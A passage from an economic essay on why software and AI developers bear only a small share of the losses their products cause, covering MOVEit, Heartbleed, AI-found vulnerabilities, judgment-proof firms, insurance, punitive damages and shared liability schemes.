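A separate problem is that buyers can't tell which software is secure. Anderson argued in 2001 that software security therefore works like the used-car market in an example by the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer at most $1,500. At that price nobody sells a good car, and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers could in principle use certificates to identify secure products, but Moore mentions payment terminals certified as tamper-proof that researchers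 broke into with paper clips.

Shipping first also gives a software firm an advantage. People choose an operating system partly because others already use it, so an early lead tends to grow. A new system must attract developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. As Moore and Anderson describe it, firms respond by shipping early and fixing problems in later versions.

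Botnets and infected neighbours support premise 2 most directly, because the victims had no dealings with the firm that could have protected them. Buyers' ignorance and the race to ship often harm the supplier's own customers. These two problems explain why a supplier doesn't lose sales when its customers suffer losses, even if they are free to leave.

### What MOVEit cost its supplier

MOVEit Transfer is a program for sending large files, such as payroll records. In May 2023 a criminal group called Clop used a previously unknown flaw in it to steal data from organisations around the world. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,098 affected organisations and more than 62 million affected people, TechTarget reported. Emsisoft's Brett Callow said 1,690 of the organisations, about 80%, had lost data through a third party, typically a contractor that handled their files. These organisations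 may not have chosen MOVEit or even heard of it.

Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* roughly estimates the victims' losses by multiplying the number of people affected by $165, IBM's average cost per record of a data breach. For 62 million people this gives $10.2 billion, though the report warns that nobody can calculate the true cost accurately. Trend Micro's *MOVEit Breach* (2023) uses the same method and also gets more than $10 billion.

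The supplier, Progress Software, reports its net costs of responding to vulnerabilities. According to Progress Software, these were $5.0 million in the nine months to August 2024 and $2.1 million in the same months of 2025. If all of this was for MOVEit, the share borne was

s = $7.1 million / ($7.1 million + $10,230 million) = 0.07%

Both numbers could be badly wrong. The $7.1 million covers only 18 months and omits the months just after the attack, when costs were probably highest. The $10.2 billion may far overstate the organisations' losses, since investigating ten million stolen records doesn't cost a thousand times as much as investigating ten thousand. That figure also leaves out whatever the people in those records lost. Even if Progress's cost was ten times higher and the victims' losses were ten times lower, s would be only about 6.5%.

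Losing customers could have raised Progress's share of the loss, but there is little sign that it did lose them. Its revenue rose every year from $531 million in fiscal 2021 to $978 million in fiscal 2025, according to edgar.tools, though partly because it bought other companies. Progress Software (2026) called 2025 its strongest year and reported net retention of 100%, meaning existing customers as a group spent about as much as before. Some customers may still have dropped MOVEit without much effect on these totals, since Progress sells many other products.

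The courts could still make these firms bear more of the losses. Progress Software (2024) told investors about three formal government investigations and private litigation over MOVEit, and warned that its insurance might not cover all the costs of such incidents. But to raise its share of the losses (s) to 10%, Progress would have to pay the victims about $1 billion, more than its 2025 revenue. Even if Delta won in full, CrowdStrike would pay about 9% of the estimated losses from its outage.

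For some attacks, nobody can calculate what share of the loss fell on the software company. In the attack on SolarWinds, which came to light in December 2020, Russian spies hid a back door in an update to the company's network-management software and used it to read the files of several American government agencies. SolarWinds could add up its bills for lawyers and investigators, but the loss of government secrets has no market price. The company's share of the total loss was probably small.

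### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

A supplier that gives its software away may bear almost none of the loss from a flaw in it. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts connections to a large part of the web. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Some of the richest companies in the world depended on OpenSSL, yet a handful of people maintained it, mostly as volunteers. The project received very little in donations and earned most of its income from consulting.

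We would expect this from free-riding. Suppose 1,000 firms use a free program, each expects to lose $10,000 a year from its flaws, and a $1 million review would halve those losses. The review would save the firms $5 million a year in total but only $5,000 each, so no firm would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

After Heartbleed, a group of large technology companies set up a fund through the Linux Foundation to support OpenSSL and similar projects. OpenSSL was no more important to them than it had been a month earlier, and the money was trivial compared with their revenues, so they had probably been spending too little before. Ignorance may explain some of the shortfall, since many users of OpenSSL did not know how few people maintained it.

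### Flaws that AI systems found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing. It gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so they can repair important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

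The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that most large video services use. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and revealed other flaws. Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells such models, but the developers of both programs can check the flaws themselves.

According to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the possible vulnerabilities to 680 projects, 3,225 of them without an outside check. The projects had patched 629.

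That 94% exaggerates the danger, because the reviewers also count real bugs that a project has good reason not to fix. Results from curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, give some idea of how much. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to the project. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and the other maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner's reports had not gone through the outside review, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so other projects may accept more.

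Other critics doubt the importance of the findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two. It counted only 217 fixes because it relied on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists fewer than a fifth of the findings. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at this work than other models and complains that Anthropic releases too few details for others to check its claims. If he is right about other models, cheap searching for vulnerabilities is even more widely available than Anthropic's figures suggest.

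### Underinvestment or a lower price?

An old flaw doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless. Suppose that finding a flaw used to take $500,000 of experts' time and now costs $20,000. If the flaw would have caused $100,000 of damage on average, it made sense to leave it alone before, but not now. If it would have caused $5 million, somebody should have paid for the search even at the old price. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know the old cost of searching and the expected damage to everyone, and we know neither for most of the flaws.

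In the two best-known examples, it looks more like flaws became easier to find. OpenBSD's developers care about security more than almost anyone, and FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Researchers had tested FFmpeg on millions of random video files for years without finding the flaw. Anthropic also lists a critical 2026 flaw in OpenSSL, twelve years after Heartbleed brought the project more money and attention. The low number of known attacks suggests that many of the flaws were not worth much to find, though attackers had little time to use them before the fixes came out.

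Repairs are a better test, because searching for vulnerabilities became cheaper but some of the other work did not. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), open-source projects had patched 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, or 6%, by 22 May 2026. By November they had patched 12% of a much larger number. Anthropic had sent more than twice as many new reports in those five months as it had before May, which probably left many maintainers little time to respond. Some also had good reason to leave trivial reports until last.

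But a shortage of people explains part of the delay. Anthropic said in October that the bottleneck was its capacity to check findings by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), and it has since passed more of the checking to maintainers. More than 90% of the 500 largest American companies run open-source software, yet some critical projects have only a few unpaid maintainers, or none, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). Curl had already stopped paying people who reported flaws, after a flood of worthless AI-written reports (Stenberg, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). The reports improved from about March 2026, which left the maintainers with even more real work.

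Companies have begun to pay for some open-source security work. In May 2026 Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find vulnerabilities and distribute tested patches, and the security firm Chainguard promised $50 million and 100 engineers. These companies sell services based on open-source software, so they can recover some of the cost from customers.

The best comparison would be between open-source software and products whose suppliers have paying customers. Premise 2 would be supported if those suppliers repaired similar flaws much faster. Anthropic's figures cannot show this because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, they leave out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

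The flaws found in 2026 are weak evidence that firms neglected security in the past, and the backlog of repairs is somewhat better evidence that they are neglecting it now. Cheaper searching for flaws can make everyone safer without correcting firms' incentives. In the exponential model, it reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion for every firm that already spends money on prevention, whatever share of the loss it bears.

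### When firms improved security anyway

Microsoft is the main counterexample to a simple version of premise 2. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted, and the company then spent heavily on security. Moore notes that this work significantly delayed Windows Vista and that Microsoft did it without any threat of liability. He adds that spending on security may have been easier once Windows dominated the market.

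Windows had dominated for years before 2002, so its dominance can't explain the timing. The worms of 2001, such as Code Red and Nimda, are a more likely cause. Hoare, who joined Microsoft's research laboratory in 1999, cites an estimate that each worldwide shutdown by hackers cost $4 billion. Microsoft didn't have to compensate the victims, but many of them were large customers deciding whether to trust its products with more of their business, so its private loss was larger than its legal bills. This fits premise 2 reasonably well, but it also shows that a supplier with no liability may spend a great deal on security.

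Most vulnerabilities in Android, Google's operating system for phones, were once memory errors, in which a program reads or writes a part of memory it shouldn't. Google reduced these errors by writing more new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of them automatically, and they now account for a minority of Android's vulnerabilities. This protects phone owners and saves Google the cost of finding and patching the errors later, so it is a shared precaution.

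Switching to a memory-safe language would help some programs much less. Stenberg calculates that it would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities (17%) that the curl project confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 fixes for a single release in October, which shows how much other work remained.

Laws that only require firms to disclose a breach have helped too. California passed the first such American law in 2002, and 44 states had one by 2010. Moore reports that Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared identity theft across states that adopted the laws at different times and found a small but statistically significant fall in fraud after each law. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found that a firm's share price fell after it reported a breach. Disclosure can thus raise s without a lawsuit, because customers and investors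 learn whom to blame, but only if the firm has customers or investors who care.

Ransomware shifted more of the loss onto the organizations attacked. A thief who copies a hospital's records mainly harms the patients, but one who encrypts the hospital's files stops it from working until it pays the ransom or restores them. This gives the hospital a stronger reason to keep backups and install patches. Patients still suffer when it cancels surgeries, and the company that wrote the vulnerable software may still pay nothing. Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, as Clop did with the MOVEit files, which again puts other people's privacy at risk.

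Attacked firms face growing costs. IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.45 million in 2023, and its 2026 study of 602 breaches found record costs worldwide and in the United States, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). But firms don't always bear these costs themselves. Dark Reading's *Orgs Face Record $4.5M Per Data Breach Incident* (2023) reports that 57% of breached organisations told IBM in 2023 they were inclined to pass the costs on to consumers. A firm can do this only if its customers will pay more rather than leave.

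### Did security adapt well enough?

In a June 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor draw an optimistic lesson from this history. Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, they write, and companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing software automatically, improving browsers and operating systems, and installing patches faster. Society did not respond by restricting access to computers. Automated testing tools called fuzzers could already find flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders learned to use them at least as well as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a further step in this direction, and prefer investment in such defences to government limits on which models companies may release.

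They don't claim that markets did all this smoothly. They write that 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to need help against AI-assisted attacks, and complain that the American government has been slow to provide it. Their account is compatible with premise 2, because firms can underinvest and still adapt, and because the organisations that worry them mostly have little money for protection and much to lose.

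They make a good case that less drastic measures can work. Breach-notification laws were cheap and seem to have reduced fraud. But the history they describe shows only that security improved, not that it reached the level firms would have chosen if they had paid for all the damage. The MOVEit estimate suggests that, twenty years after Microsoft's change of direction, a supplier could still avoid almost all of the loss.

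### Two European laws

The European Union has since begun to put more of the responsibility on suppliers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The most serious violations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

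One requirement is that a product must limit the harm it can do to services that other devices or networks provide. This is close to a purely separate precaution. Under it, a router maker could no longer ignore its routers' part in attacks on strangers just because neither the maker nor the router's owner lost anything.

The revised Product Liability Directive works through compensation instead. It makes clear that software is a product, so people injured by defective software can claim damages without proving negligence. A missing security update can count as a defect, and suppliers cannot use a licence to exclude their liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

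This would do little about the losses that make up most of the MOVEit estimate. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of personal files, but it doesn't compensate organisations for the cost of responding to a breach. A gamer knocked offline for an evening by a botnet could not claim either. The Cyber Resilience Act reaches further here, because a regulator can fine a manufacturer without finding a victim whose losses the law recognises.

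Moore opposed making all software developers liable, partly because volunteers might stop contributing to free software. Both laws largely exempt free software developed outside any business. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells becomes responsible for the whole product, so it has a reason to help maintain the free part. Moore also cites legal scholars who found that rules and liability work best together. Rules work poorly when the regulator doesn't know what to require, and liability when a firm escapes blame or can't pay.

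### How far the comparison with an AI catastrophe goes

Much of this also applies to AI. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are like the MOVEit victims who never chose the software. Buyers of an AI model can judge how well it writes code but not how well its developer guards against a rare disaster, so careful developers may find it hard to charge extra. Developers also race to release new models. A developer that expects a rival to cause the same catastrophe gains less from its own precautions, like the firm with an unprotected neighbour.

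AI developers may have better incentives than software firms in two ways. First, the leading developers are few, rich and easy to identify, whereas some of the world's most important software depends on unpaid volunteers. Second, thousands of criminals look for software flaws every day because they make money from ordinary breaches, but very few people would profit from a catastrophe that might kill them too. This second advantage disappears if the danger comes from the AI system itself or from someone who doesn't care about surviving.

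Nearly every improvement in software security came after an attack that people survived. Companies funded OpenSSL after Heartbleed, and Microsoft changed its priorities after the worms. A vulnerable program can also be repaired while most of its users are still unharmed. Suppliers bore only a small share of the losses, so these corrections were slow, but there was time to make them. The biggest difference with AI is that there might not be time after a catastrophe.

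## When the harm exceeds what the developer could ever pay

Fujitsu could have paid much more towards the Horizon scandal, and CrowdStrike towards its outage, if a court or a government had made them. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so none could cover the harm from a large enough catastrophe. Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*. Premise 3, that a developer would bear only a tiny share of the losses from an AI catastrophe, depends mainly on this limit.

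### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people behave when they could be liable for more than they own. Someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 just like one that would make them liable for $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

In the earlier spending model, a firm minimises x + p(x)·s·L, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm L. If the firm must pay for any harm it causes but its assets, A, are smaller than L, its share s is A/L, and it minimises

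x + p(x)·A

Because L no longer affects what the firm would pay, the firm takes the same care whether the harm would be twice its assets or twenty times. The remaining risk therefore stays the same, but the expected damage to others grows with L.

Shavell points out that such a firm also takes on too many dangerous projects. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose at most $100 million. It might have been better not to build the plant, however carefully the company runs it.

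A firm's incentive to take precautions depends on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, it must pay for all the harm it causes. Under the *negligence rule*, it must pay only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the risk of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $100 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $3 billion can lose no more than that. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the firm an average of only 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million, so the firm would refuse. Under the negligence rule, if a court treated the precaution as the required level of care, buying it would free the firm from liability altogether. That would save the firm an average of 2% of $3 billion, or $60 million, so it would buy the precaution.

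The negligence rule can therefore protect the public even when a firm's assets fall somewhat short of the harm. In this example, it works for any firm with more than $2.5 billion in assets, whereas strict liability requires $5 billion. But the court must know which precautions are worth taking, and nobody has much evidence about that for AI catastrophes. The careful firm also pays nothing for the 1% risk that remains, so it has too little reason to avoid the activity.

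A firm that expects to go bankrupt after an accident also has a reason to take more care, because money it spends on care is money that victims can't collect later. This makes care slightly cheaper for the firm, which in theory could even take too much. The discount hardly matters for rare accidents, because if the chance of an accident is 1%, a dollar of care effectively costs the firm 99 cents. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) also shows that firms never take too much care when care reduces only the size of the harm, not its probability.

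### A developer worth $852 billion

Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in March 2026. The table compares that value with several possible losses, assuming a court would make the company pay everything it could. The costs of the hurricane and the pandemic come from Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). The last row values each of eight billion lives at $10 million.

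| Total loss | Most the company could lose | Share borne (s) |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $125 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $852 billion | 85% |
| $10 trillion | $852 billion | 8.5% |
| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the United States) | $852 billion | 5.3% |
| $80,000 trillion (human extinction) | $852 billion | 0.001% |

The figure for extinction is too high, because no court would be left to order payment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes this point in Noema and adds that a smaller catastrophe might also stop the legal system from working. He thinks that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. A million deaths at $10 million each correspond to the $10 trillion row.

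On these figures, premise 3 is false for a $1 trillion catastrophe. A developer that bore 85% of the loss would bear a much larger share than the third or so that software developers bore in NIST's estimate. OpenAI's share falls to a third only when the loss reaches about $2.6 trillion, and to 1% at $85 trillion. Developers are also growing quickly. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, when its share of a $10 trillion loss would have been 3%. The new funding that Reuters reported in September 2026 would value it at about $1.4 trillion, raising its share to 14%.

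But victims would probably collect much less than the company's valuation, because it mostly reflects expected future profits and few people would want to buy a company that had just caused a disaster. If liquidators could raise only $50 billion, the victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe would recover 0.5% of their losses. Shareholders would still lose the full $852 billion, so the valuation is a much better measure of what might deter them than of what victims could collect.

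Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. Victims normally can't claim a shareholder's house or other investments. A pension fund with 1% of its money in the developer would lose only that 1% if the company collapsed.

Shareholders may therefore favour a gamble that is terrible for everyone else. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of adding $500 billion to the company's value and a 10% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Shareholders expect to gain $450 billion and lose $85 billion, so the release looks excellent to them. When the other victims' losses are included, the release has an expected net loss of $550 billion.

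### Evidence from environmental damage

Studies of pollution suggest that firms respond to this limit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites as strong evidence Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019). Ringleb and Wiggins found that when an input was dangerous to make, large firms tended to buy it from small firms with few assets. If something went wrong, the victims would have to sue a company that could not pay. Boomhower studied oil and gas drilling, and Trout cites his results to show that compulsory insurance can reduce the damage.

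These studies are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in AI. A small driller may be unable to pay for an ordinary spill, while a leading AI developer could pay for any accident short of a national disaster. Insurers also have longer records of spills than of AI accidents. The finding about suppliers may apply more directly to AI, since a rich technology company could leave its riskiest work to a start-up. Shavell's remedy is to extend liability to whoever controls the firm that did the harm, for example by making a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes.

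Trout thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence are bigger problems for AI developers' incentives than judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, while several start-ups probably could not. But he doesn't expect the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

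His figures for the start-ups are out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion when he wrote and had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). That strengthens his conclusion about a $20 billion bill. But he chose that amount because it is about the most that insurers could cover, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. His test is therefore of little use for judging a loss of $10 trillion, which would exceed the assets of every company he considers.

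### What insurers will cover

According to Trout, the largest property damage and liability policies are worth a few billion dollars each, and the total cover one company can buy is certainly no more than $20 billion. That is 2% of a $1 trillion loss and 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. All American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital. Spending all of it on a $10 trillion catastrophe would cover 11% of the loss and leave no surplus for other claims, such as those for fires and car crashes.

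The policies that developers already have would pay even less. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit causes one data breach and faces 50 lawsuits over it, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 combined.

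Insurers seem willing to cover smaller losses. Brokers told researchers that existing policies would generally pay for problems such as chatbots' false statements and copyright breaches, although more insurers are now writing exclusions for AI. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They compare AI insurance with cyber insurance, which also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. A post for the Institute for Law & AI lists start-ups, including Armilla AI and Testudo, that already help insurers price AI risks or offer dedicated cover.

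CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more pessimistic. It cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, applied the industry's nine usual tests of insurability to generative AI. The technology failed three and nearly failed five more. CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers can't see which models a customer uses or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist. Sharkey and Abraham could still be right about everyday losses, but neither the growth of cyber insurance nor the new start-ups suggest that anyone will soon sell a developer a trillion dollars of cover.

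### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. If a developer caused a smaller accident that revealed a risk too large to insure, the court would add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond what the victims lost, to reflect that risk.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $1 billion, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. The developer may well be able to pay $10 billion, even if it could never pay $10 trillion.

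The arithmetic comes from a standard rule for injurers who may escape a lawsuit. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if victims make an injurer pay only a fraction q of the time, courts should multiply the damages by 1/q.

This method works less well for extinction. If the loss is valued at $80,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident is 10%, the punitive damages for that accident would have to be $800 billion, nearly all that OpenAI was worth in March. If the extinction risk were 1 in 100,000, the damages would have to be $8 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay.

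A developer could also prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. In the first example, a filter that halved the smaller accidents would save the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages, even if it left the risk of catastrophe unchanged. A measure that halved the risk of catastrophe but not the smaller accidents would save the developer nothing, unless the developer could convince a court that the risk had fallen. Weil's remedy, like learning from small failures, works best when the same fault causes both the smaller accidents and the catastrophe.

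Courts would also have to decide what an accident reveals. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A court may learn a lot from such cases about how a developer tests its products, but little about whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victims' compensation. But if the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's method would require a thousand times that amount.

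### Compulsory insurance

A firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require the firm to insure. It then pays yearly premiums it can afford in place of a loss it could never pay, which makes a dangerous project expensive from the start.

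Requiring firms to buy insurance makes them more careful only if insurers can see how careful they are. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, better training won't reduce the premium. The company also no longer risks its own $200 million, since the insurer would pay. It may therefore train its staff less than it would have without insurance.

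Cyber insurance shows how hard it can be for insurers to check a customer's security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would reward good security as fire insurers reward sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to strengthen security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They gave customers long questionnaires but seldom inspected their systems, so a company could truthfully report that it required a second proof of identity at login even if it had overlooked some old accounts.

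Insurers also lacked good data. Companies left many attacks unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so past losses were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and sharply raised premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting details about an incident because people suing the insured company could obtain them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to recur with AI.

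Others give insurers more credit. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped make extra login checks standard. Trout notes that car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. These are real improvements, but an insurer can easily see whether a car has the safer design.

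Trout, who works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, accepts that a broad requirement to buy insurance could work badly. He proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer that the leading developers own together. That insurer would not have to lower its standards to compete, and it would benefit from its own safety research. His plan would forbid developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since they would only be paying themselves.

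A single insurer could inspect developers more closely, but if its policy pays at most $20 billion, it would lose no more from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from a $20 billion accident. Insurance would then have moved the judgment-proof problem from the developer to the insurer. Trout responds that measures against large accidents should also reduce the risk of still larger ones, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

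Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) compares the two policies. His 1986 paper gives the main objection to asset requirements, which is that they exclude firms able to pay for the average harm they cause. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in the worst case but only $100,000 on average. A $2 million requirement would exclude a careful owner who could easily pay the $100,000. If AI developers needed $1 trillion in assets, only a few giant companies could enter the industry.

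AI Frontiers suggests catastrophe bonds to cover what insurers can't. Investors lend money in return for interest, and lose their capital if a specified disaster occurs, so the money is available when victims need it. Investors will demand more interest if they think a developer is dangerous, which gives the developer a reason to become safer. But they would have to assess its safety, just as an insurer would. The bonds also couldn't put a price on extinction, because investors who died in it would be no worse off for losing their money.

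### Making other developers pay

Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other leading developers should cover the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to its risk, using measures such as computing power and AI revenue. He takes the idea from American schemes in which insurance companies pay the claims of a competitor that has failed.

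Suppose five developers are each worth $500 billion and one of them causes a $10 trillion catastrophe. It could cover 5% of the loss by itself, and all five could cover at most 25% if they shared liability. The responsible developer loses everything either way, so sharing liability hardly changes its own incentive. It does give the other four a new incentive, because they would have $2 trillion at stake in their rival's conduct. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on outside audits.

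A developer might take more risks if its rivals help to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. He admits that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he also considers a fixed threshold after which the rivals would contribute, as a loan to the company.

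A harder problem is that the rivals may be unable to monitor each other. Developers keep their models and plans secret, and a careful company could go bankrupt because of a danger it could not have discovered. Each company would also be tempted to leave the expense of monitoring to the others. Companies outside the country might not have to pay at all.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator must buy private insurance for its plant. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes towards the rest, up to a fixed amount per reactor. With 100 reactors and a limit of $150 million each, for instance, operators would contribute up to $15 billion in total. The law caps the industry's liability at the insurance plus these contributions, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

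American nuclear operators did start to monitor each other after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, through an institute they set up to inspect their plants. They shared liability for accidents, but they also feared stricter regulation and public hostility, so we can't tell how much the liability motivated them. Because the government also licenses every plant and can shut it down, the industry's safety record is weak evidence that liability alone keeps plants safe.

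The cap protects operators from part of the loss, and Congress introduced it because companies and their insurers would otherwise have been reluctant to build reactors. But removing a cap doesn't guarantee that the operator can pay. Japanese law set no limit on an operator's liability, yet after the 2011 Fukushima disaster the operator needed the state's help to compensate victims.

### Penalties before any harm occurs

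All these remedies except insurance premiums and bond interest depend on collecting money after something has gone wrong. A government could instead make developers deposit capital and forfeit it if they release a model that hasn't passed a safety test, even if the model does no harm.

The penalty could then match the expected loss instead of the actual one. If an unsafe release had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, a $100 billion penalty would be enough, provided the government caught every violation. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to be $200 billion. A developer worth $852 billion could conceivably pay either sum, and a court would still exist to order the payment.

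Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives another reason for a penalty that falls only on the developer responsible. Tan models two players racing to deploy an AI system that can do all human mental work. A disaster would ruin both players whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect when each chooses to deploy. In the model, a penalty on only the player who caused the disaster does affect that choice, and it removes the pressure to deploy recklessly once it equals the two players' combined loss from the disaster. Giving the loser of the race part of the winner's gains would also help, because coming second would matter less.

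Tan accepts that nobody could collect the penalty after an existential disaster but argues that it would still deter developers. A developer can't tell in advance whether a badly controlled system would cause a disaster that people survive or one they don't, so it must consider the cases in which it would have to pay. This works only if survivable disasters are likely enough, and small enough for the developer to pay for. A deposit that the developer forfeits at release doesn't depend on either condition.

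The main objection to forfeits is that someone must decide in advance what counts as unsafe. A poor test would lead to forfeits for harmless releases and none for dangerous ones. A developer would also have to leave a very large sum idle, which would favour the richest companies. And once a government has a test it trusts, it could forbid any release that fails.

### Rules set in advance

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives a general economic account of when governments should set safety rules instead of relying on lawsuits. It compares the two on four points. Liability works better where firms know more about the danger than the government does. Rules work better where firms couldn't pay for the harm or where victims might never sue. The fourth point is the cost of running each system. Inspectors cost money all the time, while lawsuits cost money only after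 an accident. However, Shavell's 2008 survey reports estimates that every dollar a victim receives costs at least another dollar in legal and other expenses.

Two of these points favor rules for AI catastrophes. The harm could far exceed a developer's assets, and victims might be dead or unable to prove which company was responsible. Rules also don't depend on the developer's wealth, since a company with $10 million can obey an order to test its model just as well as one with $1 trillion.

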